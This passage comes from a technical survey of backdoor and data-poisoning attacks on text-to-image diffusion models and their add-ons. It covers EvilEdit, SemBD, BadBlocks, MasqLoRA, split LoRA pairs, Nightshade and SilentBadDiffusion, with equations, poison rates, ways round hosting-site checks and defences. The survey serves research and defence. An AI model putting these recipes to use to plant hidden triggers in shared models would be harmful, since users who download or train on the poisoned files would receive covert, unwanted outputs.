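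Guo and colleagues criticise EvilEdit for treating each concept in isolation. If the trigger "cat" produces a zebra, then "a man feeds a cat" may give an implausible picture, because the rest of the scene still suits a cat. Their method, REDEditing, uses a language model to list matching attributes, such as cats eating fish and zebras eating grass, and redirects each cat attribute to its zebra counterpart in the same edit. It also keeps the target's keys and values fixed so that prompts for a zebra still work. They report a success rate 11% higher than the best earlier methods and a 24% improvement in stealth.

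### A meaning as the trigger

EvilEdit and BadT2I respond to particular strings, which a defender can look for by testing candidate words. Chen and colleagues designed SemBD to respond to a meaning, however it is phrased. Its trigger is a combination of subject, action, object and scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden.

They write 11 prompts with this meaning and encode them as $c_1,\dots,c_{11}$. They also cut the prompts into fragments $r_j$ that contain only part of the meaning. Then they adjust the key and value matrices to minimise

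$$\sum_i\|W^*c_i-Wc_{tar}\|^2+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\sum_j\|W^*r_j-Wr_j\|^2$$

with $\lambda_{\text{reg}}=0.5$ and the errors in the values weighted twice as heavily as those in the keys. The objective is quadratic like EvilEdit's, but they minimise it with 800 gradient steps. The fragments do the same job as EvilEdit's whitelist and BadT2I's near misses.

Chen and colleagues use a simple bound to explain why new wordings of the trigger also work. If the vectors of two prompts differ by at most $\varepsilon$, their keys differ by at most $\varepsilon\|W_K\|$ and their values by at most $\varepsilon\|W_V\|$, so the denoiser reacts to both in nearly the same way. The bound also applies to a prompt that is similar to the trigger but means something else, so the attack needs the fragments to keep the region small.

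To test this, they had GPT-5 write 100 new prompts with the trigger's meaning, and made more sets that left out parts of that meaning. The table gives the share of prompts that activated the backdoor.

| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Full meaning in new words | 100% | 100% |
| Subject missing | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action missing | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object missing | 3.0% | 0% |
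| Scene missing | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two elements missing | 0% | 2.0% |
| Related meaning | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | 0% | 0% |

The backdoor responds to the prompt's meaning, but less precisely than the paper's main results suggest. In those results, the false activation rate was 3.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5.7% on SDXL, compared with about 80% when training left out prompt fragments. These rates apparently come from tests on fragments like those used in training. When a full prompt was missing only its subject, SDXL produced the target more than a third of the time.

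Chen and colleagues say that lower similarity to the trigger generally means fewer false activations, but the relation is weak on SDXL. Prompts without the subject had an average similarity of 0.91 to the trigger prompts and activated the backdoor 37.8% of the time, while prompts without the action had a higher similarity, 0.93, and activated it 13.4% of the time. Prompts with the full meaning scored only 0.94. Like VillanDiffusion's caption triggers, SemBD can't easily separate prompts that the encoder places close together.

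SemBD also changes ordinary images more than EvilEdit does. LPIPS measures the visible difference between two images and is 0 for identical ones. The LPIPS between images from the clean and backdoored models was 0.33 for SemBD and 0.19 for EvilEdit. SemBD lowered the CLIP score on clean prompts from 26.4 to 25.3, whereas EvilEdit raised it slightly. SemBD had the best FID in the comparison, but FID doesn't measure whether each image fits its prompt.

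The target usually contains several related objects, because a single object makes the attention maps of triggered prompts unusually similar. A detector that looks for this similarity caught every triggered prompt when the target was a single object, but only 26% when it contained several. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after further fine-tuning on clean images.

### How much of the denoiser has to change

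The attacks differ widely in how many weights they alter. BadT2I trains all 859 million parameters of the U-Net, while EvilEdit and SemBD change only the key and value matrices. *Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks* (2026) presents two more attacks that alter few parameters. AttnBackdoor fine-tunes the key and value matrices with a personalization method and ties the trigger to one specific object. SemBackdoor changes a matrix in the text encoder and replaces a whole class of objects, much as the TWIST attack does. AttnBackdoor and SemBackdoor reached success rates of 97.2% and 98.6%.

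The paper reports that AttnBackdoor alters about 5% of the parameters and SemBackdoor 0.3%. Wang and colleagues give 2.2% for the same key and value matrices, so the 5% may include the rest of the cross-attention layers. The paper also claims to cut parameter changes and training time by a factor of 10 to 100. However, it wrongly describes Rickrolling as fine-tuning the entire system, so its comparison with earlier attacks may not be fully reliable.

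An attacker can also save effort by training only part of the U-Net. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) freezes almost all of it and trains 18 million parameters in the last of the upsampling blocks, which enlarge the image again in the second half of the network. The triggers were an invisible character, a phrase and a Greek letter, and the target was a fixed picture.

| Model | ASR | FID, clean model | FID, backdoored model | Structural similarity to the target |
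|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.95% | 17.98 | 18.78 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 99.82% | 24.74 | 22.23 | 0.71 |
| Realistic Vision 4.0 | 99.97% | 19.97 | 19.37 | 0.81 |

A structural similarity of 0.69 means the output is recognisable but far from an exact copy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a single block has limited ability to reconstruct the target, and that detailed targets become hard to reproduce at poison rates below 10%.

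Training more blocks didn't necessarily help, and training too many weakened the backdoor. The paper is less clear about which layers inside the block matter. According to its text, the normalization layers and transformer blocks are enough to plant the backdoor, and the convolutional ResNet layers only preserve image quality. A figure caption instead gives the ResNet layers and transformer blocks as the minimum. In both accounts, no single kind of layer is enough, and the transformer blocks, which contain the cross-attention, are necessary.

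BadBlocks trains less than twice as fast as BadT2I in total, although the difference per pass is much larger. One pass over 20,000 examples takes 1.4 hours and 5.6 GB of graphics memory with BadBlocks, compared with 7.5 hours and 18.5 GB with BadT2I. But Wu and colleagues train BadBlocks for five passes, or about seven hours. BadT2I's pixel version takes 2,000 steps with 16 examples each, which is 1.6 passes, or about 12 hours at the same speed. The reduction in memory matters more than the time saved because it lets an attacker use an ordinary gaming card.

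Wu and colleagues also report that attacking the whole U-Net raised the FID by 73%, compared with about 4% for BadBlocks. Zhai and colleagues never saw a rise above 4% with BadT2I, so the 73% probably comes from training without a frozen copy. The result that one block is enough still seems sound, and *STEDiff* also finds a lot of redundancy in backdoor fine-tuning.

### Common words as triggers

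Users are unlikely to type triggers such as a zero-width space or "mignneko" by accident. *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses everyday words such as "cat", "hand" and "rider". This is difficult because the model already strongly associates "cat" with pictures of cats, and the attack has to override that association.

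They solve this by changing the target images. They write a natural prompt that contains the trigger, such as "A mouse and a cat", and then alter the target picture imperceptibly so that its CLIP embedding is closer to the prompt's. This closer match makes fine-tuning on the pairs easier. With ten such examples, they report success rates above 90% and hardly any loss of quality on prompts without the trigger. The targets they illustrate include a plain colour and a chessboard.

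The effect of only ten examples depends on how often training repeats them and how many clean examples surround them, so ten pictures on the open web would not necessarily corrupt a large model. A common trigger also makes the backdoor easier to notice. If every prompt with "cat" produces a chessboard, users will see the problem as soon as they ask for a cat, even though tests on prompts without the word won't reveal it. The approach works better with a target that looks plausible in context than with a fixed picture.

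### Transformer denoisers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from U-Nets. Zhai and colleagues and Chou and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, SemBD's tests covered version 1.5 and SDXL, and BadBlocks' tests included version 2.1 and Realistic Vision. EvilEdit, REDEditing and AttnBackdoor all change the cross-attention matrices of the older U-Net design. Dai and colleagues claim that their method works across different generators without redesign, but they illustrate it with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and don't show that it works on a transformer.

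EvilEdit's calculation probably won't work unchanged on the MM-DiT in Stable Diffusion 3. It needs one fixed trigger vector $c_{tr}$ for all layers, but in an MM-DiT this vector depends on the image and the time step from the second layer on. The separate summary of the prompt would also still represent the original text. BadT2I's losses avoid this problem because they compare only the denoiser's final outputs. BadBlocks could in principle train a few transformer layers instead of an upsampling block, but its choice of block comes from experiments on U-Nets, which an attacker would have to repeat on the MM-DiT.

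## Small fine-tunes as carriers: textual inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA

Most attacks on the text encoder or the denoiser require the victim to download a whole altered component. A less conspicuous method is to put the backdoor in a personalization file, which users load on top of a base model they already trust.

### What each method changes

Textual inversion adds a new word, say "[V]", to the text encoder's dictionary. It then searches for a vector $v$ for this word that makes the frozen generator reproduce the training pictures:

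$$v^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb E\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(v))\|^2$$

Here $c(v)$ is the encoded caption, such as "a photo of [V]". Training changes only the vector $v$, which has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the shared file is about 3 kilobytes.

DreamBooth minimises the same loss but trains the denoiser and leaves the dictionary and text encoder unchanged. The new name has to consist of tokens the encoder already knows, so the tokenizer splits "[V]" into "[", "V" and "]". Users have to download the whole denoiser, which is about 1.7 gigabytes for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 16 bits per weight.

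LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+\alpha BA$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ is $m$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $n$, where the rank $r$ is a small number such as 4 or 16. The user sets the strength $\alpha$ when loading the file. One layer needs $r(m+n)$ new numbers, whereas $W$ has $mn$. For example, a key matrix that turns a 768-number prompt vector into a 1,280-number key has 983,040 numbers, but a rank-4 LoRA for it has only 8,192. LoRA files are often between 2 and 200 megabytes, according to *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

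Textual inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA all teach the generator to link a name to some pictures, and none of them checks that the name describes the pictures. An attacker can use the same software as everyone else to train the name "beautiful car" on photographs of a dog.

### A few pictures under the wrong name

In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors with textual inversion and DreamBooth. For each backdoor, they used four to six photographs of one object and trained for 2,000 steps with textual inversion or 300 with DreamBooth. The target is a particular object, such as one specific dog or backpack, whereas BadT2I's object backdoor can only turn a dog into a cat, with no control over which cat.

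They compared several kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Textual inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| "[V]" alone | Works, but "[V] car" gives a car with the target's texture | Works some of the time |
| "[V]" with an ordinary word | Works, and the ordinary word keeps its meaning | Works some of the time, mostly through "[V]" |
| "beautiful car" | Works, and both words keep their meanings | Works some of the time, and changes both words |

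Textual inversion adds the phrase "beautiful car" to the dictionary as a single new token with its own vector, separate from those of "beautiful" and "car". DreamBooth keeps the phrase as two existing tokens, so the denoiser has to generate a dog from a prompt that the encoder places close to ordinary cars.

Huang and colleagues measured success by generating 100 images per backdoor and using CLIP to classify each as closer to the target's category or to the category named in the trigger. Across 15 objects and two triggers, textual inversion succeeded 93% to 100% of the time, averaging 99.3%. DreamBooth's success rate ranged from 44% to 100%.

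They also varied how many of six training pictures showed the target, a dog, and filled the rest with car or fridge pictures that matched the trigger's ordinary meaning. With textual inversion, two dog pictures gave a success rate of at most 2%, three gave 49% to 75%, and five gave at least 98%. DreamBooth with the trigger "[V] car" reached only 15% with five dog pictures and 77% with six. These tests measure how well the attack tolerates contradictory examples, but they don't show how well it would work with a single picture alone. They suggest that one stray image in a training folder won't accidentally create a backdoor.

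### Why DreamBooth disturbs clean prompts

The two methods differ even more on prompts without the trigger. The table gives averages over ten backdoored models for each method. Accuracy is the share of images that CLIP assigns to the requested category, and the FID uses images from the clean model as its reference.

| Requested object | Clean model: accuracy, FID | Textual inversion: accuracy, FID | DreamBooth: accuracy, FID |
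|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 98%, 10.6 | 99%, 10.2 | 9%, 82.3 |
| Clock | 100%, 6.0 | 100%, 5.8 | 41%, 66.5 |
| Dog | 100%, 8.9 | 100%, 8.6 | 43%, 74.8 |
| Car | 100%, 18.0 | 99%, 17.2 | 21%, 85.0 |

With textual inversion, a prompt without the new entry goes through the same weights as before, so the same starting noise gives the same image. The small differences in the table come from different random seeds.

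DreamBooth changes weights that every prompt uses. If the training caption contributes a prompt vector $c$, one training step changes a key matrix by $\Delta W=-\eta\,g\,c^\top$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the key. The key for a vector $c'$ from another prompt then shifts by $-\eta\,g\,(c^\top c')$. As with EvilEdit, the shift grows with the overlap between the two vectors, and "a photo of a [V] car" has a lot in common with "a photo of a backpack". Changes to denoiser layers that don't take the prompt as input affect every image.

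Training the denoiser doesn't have to cause this damage. BadT2I also trains the whole denoiser, but it uses a frozen copy to keep clean images almost as good as before. DreamBooth, as Huang and colleagues used it, apparently did too little to preserve the other concepts.

Textual inversion looks like the better attack on these numbers, but its trigger is easier to find than Huang and colleagues suggest. They consider testing the new dictionary entries as a defence, but object that a victim can't tell which of tens of thousands of entries are new. However, the original encoder's dictionary is public, so comparing the two would reveal the additions immediately. A stand-alone textual inversion file is also hard to disguise. It usually contains a single word, which leaves no room for a hidden function alongside the advertised one, and if that word produces the wrong object, the user will notice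 on first use.

### An add-on that works as advertised

*When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MasqLoRA, an attack that uses LoRA add-ons trained to draw a particular kind of car when the prompt says "car" and a cat, dog or plane when it says "cool car". In the training set, 30% of the pictures have captions that don't match them, and the rest are captioned normally.

Simply training a LoRA on this mixture produced the target in only about 5% of triggered images. Lyu and colleagues blame the low rank, which they think makes it hard for an add-on to treat two similar phrases very differently. But low rank alone can't be the obstacle, because EvilEdit's basic edit changes each matrix by a rank-one term, and VillanDiffusion used LoRA to plant unusual words as triggers. The failure more likely comes from combining a natural trigger with a training loss computed only on the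 predicted noise. VillanDiffusion's triggers also failed when they barely changed the caption's encoding.

MasqLoRA therefore also trains the text encoder, and uses a loss that acts directly on the trigger word's vector. Let $s_p$ be the cosine similarity of this vector to the target word's ("cat") and $s_n$ its similarity to the ordinary word's ("car"). The extra loss is

$$L_{\text{con}}=(1-s_p)^2+(1+s_n)^2$$

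This loss alone wouldn't make the trigger a precise alias for the target, which is how Lyu and colleagues describe the result. The loss is lowest when the trigger's vector points in the direction of "cat" minus "car". If the vectors for "cat" and "car" have a similarity of 0.6, the trigger's similarity to "cat" is then only 0.45. The loss probably helps mainly by moving the trigger far from "car", so that the ordinary diffusion loss can easily associate cat pictures with it. MasqLoRA also gives mismatched examples extra weight at the noisiest steps, where the denoiser determines the overall layout of the image.

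Lyu and colleagues tested the add-ons on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The figures are averages over the three targets, with 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images per target. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether the target appeared in the images. FID and LPIPS compare the images with those from a benign add-on.

| Add-on | ASR | CLIP score, no trigger | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, version 1.5 | 0% | 32.36 | – | – |
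| Plain poisoned, version 1.5 | 5.4% | 32.26 | 15.54 | 0.117 |
| MasqLoRA, version 1.5 | 99.8% | 31.42 | 15.97 | 0.118 |
| Benign, SDXL | 0% | 32.61 | – | – |
| Plain poisoned, SDXL | 4.9% | 32.31 | 15.49 | 0.114 |
| MasqLoRA, SDXL | 99.6% | 32.01 | 15.79 | 0.117 |

MasqLoRA's images differ from the benign add-on's about as much as those of the plain poisoned LoRA, which has hardly any working backdoor, so the add-on keeps its advertised function. But all the clean images came from one prompt, "a photo of a car", so they are weak evidence of how it handles "fast car" or "cool jacket". The backdoor can also spread to neighbouring words. When Lyu and colleagues gave the extra loss too much weight, prompts for a plain car began to produce cats.

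*LoRango* (2026) reran MasqLoRA on SDXL with 3,000 images and measured a success rate of 90.3%. This is lower than the original 99.6% but still confirms that the attack works.

### Rescaling, combining and changing the base model

An attacker can't control whether people turn down an add-on's strength, load others alongside it or apply it to a different base model. Lyu and colleagues tested only combinations of MasqLoRA files with one another. When they stacked four object add-ons, the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6% and the CLIP score on clean prompts fell from 31.2 to 27.3. With four style add-ons, success fell from 81.4% to 65.5%. A user might notice the loss of quality before the backdoor, but is unlikely to have four backdoored files on one computer.

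Chen and colleagues studied more realistic conditions with an attack called PoisonLoRA. They train the add-on to keep working after small harmful changes to its weights, so that it will tolerate different base models and strengths. In the example they plot, the backdoor hardly worked at half strength but worked most of the time at full strength for three of the four targets. Turning an add-on down may therefore disable its backdoor, but it also weakens the style the user wanted.

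When a backdoored add-on was merged with an ordinary one at equal weight, most triggered prompts still produced the target. Success dropped sharply, in some cases to about a fifth, when the ordinary add-on had one and a half times the weight. Chen and colleagues also report that the backdoor survives a change of base model and repeated merging. Users often upload merged add-ons as new files, so they may pass on a backdoor without knowing it.

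A different architecture seems to be a bigger obstacle than a different version of the same model. In *LoRango*'s tests, MasqLoRA succeeded in 4 of 20 images on Stable Diffusion 3 and 5 of 20 on Flux. These samples are tiny, and training settings designed for a U-Net may not have suited the newer models. The low-rank adapters of *Tuning Just Enough* worked on Stable Diffusion 3, so that model's architecture doesn't rule out this kind of attack.

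### A backdoor split between two files

Because users often combine add-ons, an attack can also use two files, neither of which shows the backdoor on its own. *LoRango* describes a pair of LoRAs, each with a useful advertised function. One adds a faint, fixed pattern to the denoiser's internal activations. The other contains two branches that cancel each other unless this pattern is present. Loading the two files together therefore triggers the backdoor, even with an ordinary prompt.

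Loading two LoRAs just adds their matrices to the base weights, so it may seem surprising that a pair can do something neither file does alone. The effect comes from the denoiser's nonlinear functions. In simplified form, the second add-on contributes

$$R\approx u\,\big[\phi(b+\delta)-\phi(b)\big]$$

to a layer's output. Here $\phi$ is one of the denoiser's built-in nonlinear functions, $b$ is its usual input, $u$ is the change that the attacker wants, and $\delta$ is the shift caused by the first add-on's pattern. Without the partner, $\delta$ is zero and the bracket vanishes.

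| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Either file alone, version 1.5 and SDXL | 2.8% to 4.6% |
| Matching pair, version 1.5 | 97.9% |
| Matching pair, SDXL | 98.7% |
| Matching pair with four unrelated add-ons, SDXL | 87% to 99% |
| Matching pair on RealVisXL, a variant of SDXL | 95% to 100% |
| Matching pair retrained for Stable Diffusion 3 (20 images) | 95% |
| Matching pair retrained for Flux (20 images) | 80% |

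The attacker still has to get people to load both files together, for example by advertising a character and a style that go well with each other.

### How add-ons spread and what hosting sites check

Users find add-ons on sites such as Civitai, LibLib and Hugging Face. Many pages list "trigger words", but there the term just means words that call up the add-on's advertised subject or style. Chen and colleagues cite a case study that counted 868,069 LoRAs trained on Civitai per month, and note that the most popular files get hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads. People choose mainly by preview images, descriptions and ratings.

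According to Chen and colleagues, the sites' moderation relies mainly on automated scanners and human reviewers checking the preview images, which the uploader chooses. Civitai and LibLib also compare file hashes to catch reposts of existing add-ons, but changing a single weight gives a file a new hash. Neither site flagged the poisoned add-ons that Chen and colleagues uploaded. The researchers kept the files private and deleted them after the tests, so the result doesn't show whether later scans or user reports would have caught a public file.

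A malware scan can't rule out a backdoor either. It looks for code that could harm the computer when someone opens the file, but a backdoored LoRA may contain only matrices of numbers. The backdoor's effect appears only when a generator runs with the LoRA and receives the trigger.

Lyu and colleagues propose a check that does test the weights. An auditor measures how similar the encodings of "car" and "cool car" are in the base model, then loads the add-on and measures again. A benign add-on changed the similarity only slightly, while MasqLoRA made it collapse. The auditor has to guess which phrases to try, but can start with common adjectives paired with the add-on's advertised subject. This check wouldn't find a backdoor split between two files, because that kind of backdoor needs no trigger in the prompt. To find one, a site would have to test add-ons in combination, and even 10,000 files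 form about 50 million pairs.

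## Poisoned training data: what an attacker can do without touching the model

In the attacks described so far, the victim loads a file that the attacker made. An attacker who supplies only training images and captions has much less control. *BackdoorDM* describes the earlier attacks as minimizing a weighted sum of a backdoor loss and a utility loss, but this attacker can't add either one. The developer trains with the ordinary diffusion loss and decides how long to train, how many other images to include and which captions to use. The attacker can't use noise triggers either, because the training program samples the noise.

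Data alone can still work because the ordinary loss teaches the denoiser to reproduce whatever the dataset contains. With an ideal denoiser, a sampler draws the images that belong to a prompt in the proportions in which they occur in training. If $n$ clean images and $k$ poisoned ones have the same prompt, the share of poisoned outputs is

$$\frac{k}{n+k}$$

The size of the dataset doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a dataset has a billion images and 10,000 of them belong to a certain prompt. An attacker who added 10,000 poisoned images for that prompt would control half of its outputs, although the poisoned images would make up only 0.001% of the dataset. In practice the denoiser generalizes between similar prompts, so $n$ should count all the images related to the concept.

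### Nightshade

Nightshade, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, is a tool for poisoning images. Its developers intended it to help artists and other image owners deter companies from collecting pictures from the web against the owners' wishes. It relies on what the developers call concept sparsity, which means that a model may train on billions of images, but usually only thousands of them relate to any one concept.

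The simplest way to poison the concept "car" would be to caption photographs of cows as cars. Anyone who looked at the pairs would notice, and so would a program that compares images with captions. The photographs would also differ from one another in pose, background and lighting, so they would pull the model in many directions at once. Nightshade avoids both problems in three steps:

1. It takes real photographs of cars with captions that mention a car.
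2. It uses a clean generator to make typical pictures of a cow. One of these, $x_a$, serves as the anchor.
3. It looks for a small change $\delta$ to the photograph $x$ that brings its features close to the anchor's.

The last step solves

$$\min_\delta\;\|F(x+\delta)-F(x_a)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta)<p$$

Here $F$ is the feature extractor of an image generator, and $p$ limits the visible difference. In a latent diffusion model, $F$ is the network that compresses images into latents. The denoiser receives these latents instead of pixels, so it trains on the word "car" paired with a latent close to that of a cow image, while a person checking the pair sees a car and a correct caption.

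With 50 such images, an attack on SDXL was very likely to succeed, and the poisoned model drew a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car. Across the four models the developers tested, roughly a hundred images were enough to corrupt a concept. The poison also worked on models with a different feature extractor, though less strongly.

The developers started with an already trained SDXL and continued its training on about 100,000 clean images. Only a small part of these would have shown cars, so 50 poisoned images were a sizeable share of what the model received on that subject. A trained model also already fits clean pictures of cars, so their effects on the weights largely cancel out, while the poisoned images all push the model towards the same kind of cow. Fifty images would probably have much less effect on a model trained from scratch on billions of images. The developers did poison one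 smaller model from the start of its training, but its dataset had only about a million images.

The damage spreads to related concepts. Poisoning "dog" also affects prompts for a puppy or a husky, and poisoning "fantasy art" affects prompts for a dragon, so a user can't simply switch to a synonym to avoid the poison. The spread comes from overlap between prompt vectors, which also explains why DreamBooth backdoors disturb clean prompts. When the developers poisoned a few hundred concepts in one model, the model began to fail on prompts unrelated to any of them. An attack on that scale would require many people to poison images of many different things, which is plausible if a tool is popular but difficult for a lone attacker.

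Nightshade is not quite a backdoor by the definition used for the other attacks. Its trigger is an ordinary word that users type all the time, so the poisoned model fails the utility condition for everyone who wants a car. The attack doesn't need to stay secret after training, because it is meant to make unlicensed images expensive to use, and a developer who notices cows in place of cars and has to retrain bears that expense. A malicious version would work better on a rare concept, such as a small company's product, because few people would test that concept and few clean images would compete with the poison.

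### Cleaning the images before training

A developer can also try to remove the poison before training. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) relies on tools such as Nightshade being freely available. Anyone can run such a tool on their own pictures and train a model on the difference between the results and the originals. LightShed learns in this way what the perturbation looks like, then recognises it in new images and removes it. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*, the cleaned images can be used for training again.

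Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed identified 99.98% of the images treated with Nightshade and wrongly flagged none of the untreated ones. At that rate, a developer could skip the removal step and discard the flagged images, and only about two poisoned images in 10,000 would get through. This would be a partial success for the artist, whose discarded pictures would be kept out of training instead of being cleaned and used.

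A single trained LightShed model can also recognise several kinds of protective perturbation. The tools LightShed defeated include *Glaze*, an earlier one that protects an artist's style. Attackers can also use general-purpose models that redraw an image, without studying the protection tools. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that these models threaten protective perturbations, and that the threat may grow as the models improve.

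The results are less reassuring about a malicious attacker, who has no reason to publish their tool. Without it, a developer can't generate matching examples to train a detector on. LightShed might still recognise a private method that leaves similar traces, but its detection rate for Nightshade is weak evidence that it would. Redrawing every image is a more general defence, though it would be expensive for a dataset of billions and would replace the original details with generated ones.

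### A picture delivered in parts

Poisoned pairs can also look innocent without a hidden perturbation. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, called SilentBadDiffusion. The attacker owns the copyright to an image and wants a company's model to reproduce it so that they can sue the company. The training data must not contain the image or anything that closely resembles it.

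The attack therefore cuts the image into parts. A language model that can process pictures describes each main element with a phrase, and a segmentation model uses the phrases to cut out the elements. For each phrase, another language model writes new captions containing it, and an inpainting model paints a new scene around the element to match each caption. If the original shows a fox in a green waistcoat beside a crooked lighthouse, one poisoned image might put the same fox in a kitchen, and another might put the lighthouse in a desert.

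Finally, the attacker compares each new picture with the original using a copy-detection network, and regenerates any that are too similar. If $F$ is the similarity score, $x^t$ the copyrighted image, $y^t$ the trigger prompt and $\tilde M$ the trained model, the attack has to satisfy two conditions:

$$F\big(\tilde M(y^t),\,x^t\big)>\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{x\,\in\,\text{poison}}F(x,\,x^t)<\tau$$

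The output must resemble the original closely enough to count as a copy, while every poisoned image must differ enough not to. Wang and colleagues treat a similarity score above 0.5 as a sign of infringement, following earlier research on copying.

The trigger is a prompt that combines all the phrases. Each phrase alone produces one harmless element, but together they lead the model to reassemble the picture. Unlike Nightshade, this is a backdoor, because users are unlikely to type the full combination by chance. The trigger also needs no odd characters or invented words that a text filter could remove.

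Wang and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned with a poison rate of 0.20% can produce the copyrighted image and still perform similarly to the original model on other prompts. They restrict the attack to images that weren't in the model's initial training data, because a suitable prompt might otherwise produce the image without any poisoning.

The claim that stronger models are easier to attack rests on a comparison of five versions of Stable Diffusion, in which the attack succeeded after fewer training steps on the more advanced versions. The explanation is plausible, since the attack relies on remembering details and combining several concepts in one scene, which stronger models do better. But the versions also differ in their training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of general ability. Needing fewer training steps also doesn't necessarily mean needing fewer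 poisoned images.

The plan is weak as a way to win a lawsuit because the company could search its training data for the phrases in the trigger prompt and find a set of pictures that share cut-out elements with the plaintiff's work. The technique may be more useful to someone who wants a model to produce a picture that its developer has excluded from the data.

### Mislabelled images, as in attacks on classifiers

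The oldest way to poison an image classifier is to stamp a pattern on some training images and give them the wrong label. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried this on diffusion models in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, using the ordinary training loss and sampler. *BackdoorDM* includes their method as BiBadDiff.

In one experiment, they trained Stable Diffusion on ImageNette, a dataset of ten kinds of object, with captions such as "A photo of a garbage truck". They stamped a fixed pattern on pictures of the other nine classes and captioned those pictures as garbage trucks. No real picture of a garbage truck had the pattern. At a poison rate of 10%, they asked the trained model for 1,000 garbage trucks and sorted the results with a separate classifier:

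| Generated image | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong object, with the pattern | 54% |
| Garbage truck, with the pattern | 19.4% |
| Wrong object, without the pattern | 0.5% |
| Garbage truck, without the pattern | 26.1% |

Prompts for the other classes worked normally. The FID for them was 22.88 with one pattern and 22.94 with another, compared with 22.91 for a model trained on clean data.

Pan and colleagues call the pattern a trigger, but it appears in the generator's output, whereas a classifier's trigger is stamped on the input image. The user's text prompt activates the effect, so, as with Nightshade, anyone who requests a garbage truck will see the result. If the pattern were a company's logo, the effect would resemble Silent Branding, an attack that gets logos into images without a special prompt.

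The pattern appeared in 73.4% of the images generated from the garbage truck prompt. If the ten classes are equally large, real garbage trucks and the mislabelled pictures each make up 10% of the dataset, so half of the training images with the garbage truck caption would have the pattern. On that assumption, the model raised the pattern's share from 50% to 73.4%, an increase that Pan and colleagues call trigger amplification. Comparing 73.4% with the 10% poison rate would overstate the increase. Pan and colleagues also compare generated images with training images that have the same caption, and they find amplification at every poison rate they tested.

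The formula $k/(n+k)$ also predicts that about half of the outputs should show the wrong object, which is close to the 54% in the table. It doesn't predict the 19.4% of real trucks with the pattern, since the training set contained no such pictures. The model seems to have learned the pattern as a separate feature that goes with the caption, so it adds the pattern to trucks too. Raising the guidance weight, a setting that makes the sampler follow the prompt more strongly, made the amplification worse.

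Which of the two kinds of faulty image is more common depends on the poison rate. With 1% of the dataset poisoned, most images with the pattern showed a correct garbage truck. From about 5%, wrong objects with the pattern became more common and patterned trucks less common. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. But a poison rate of 1% means that about one in eleven pictures captioned "garbage truck" is mislabelled, and 5% means one in three, so the model's mistakes may simply follow the growing share of wrong examples.

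Amplification can help a defender. Pan and colleagues ran three existing detectors of poisoned data on both the training set and images generated by the poisoned model. All three did better on the generated images in every setting, although the gain ranged from negligible to large. One detector's AUROC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) rose from 0.87 to 0.99 for one pattern at a 5% poison rate. However, the developer has to train the generator first, which is expensive for a large dataset.

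Training a classifier on images from the generator instead of the poisoned dataset reduced the success rate of attacks on the classifier to less than 2% for three kinds of pattern, at a 1% poison rate on ImageNette. This worked less well on Caltech15, a dataset with fifteen classes, where the success rate at 1% was still 30% for one pattern and 48% for another. The classifier also lost between 2 and 9 percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures at that poison rate.

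When Pan and colleagues put the pattern on images that appeared several times in the dataset, the model copied its training images more closely and produced more wrong objects. Removing near-duplicates, which developers do for other reasons, should therefore help a little against this kind of poisoning.

### When the caption fits the picture

Mislabelling's main weakness is that anyone can see it. Clean-label attacks on classifiers address this by altering the images but leaving their labels correct. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), these attacks generally need a higher poison rate than mislabelling and still succeed less often.

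*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) claims the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models. The claim depends on a narrow definition of "clean-label", because SilentBadDiffusion also uses matching image-caption pairs, and Pan and colleagues tested a clean-label variant of their attack, though that variant only made the pattern appear on correct objects. The newer attack combines a hidden text trigger with an almost invisible perturbation to the images, similar to Nightshade's.

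The details and figures that follow come from PaperNotes' third-party summary of *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The trigger combines two changes to the caption. The attacker replaces the main noun with a synonym, such as "female" for "woman", and rebuilds the sentence around an opening clause, such as "When talking on the phone". Either change alone is common enough in normal English. The model should produce the target, such as a nude image or a handgun, only when both are present.

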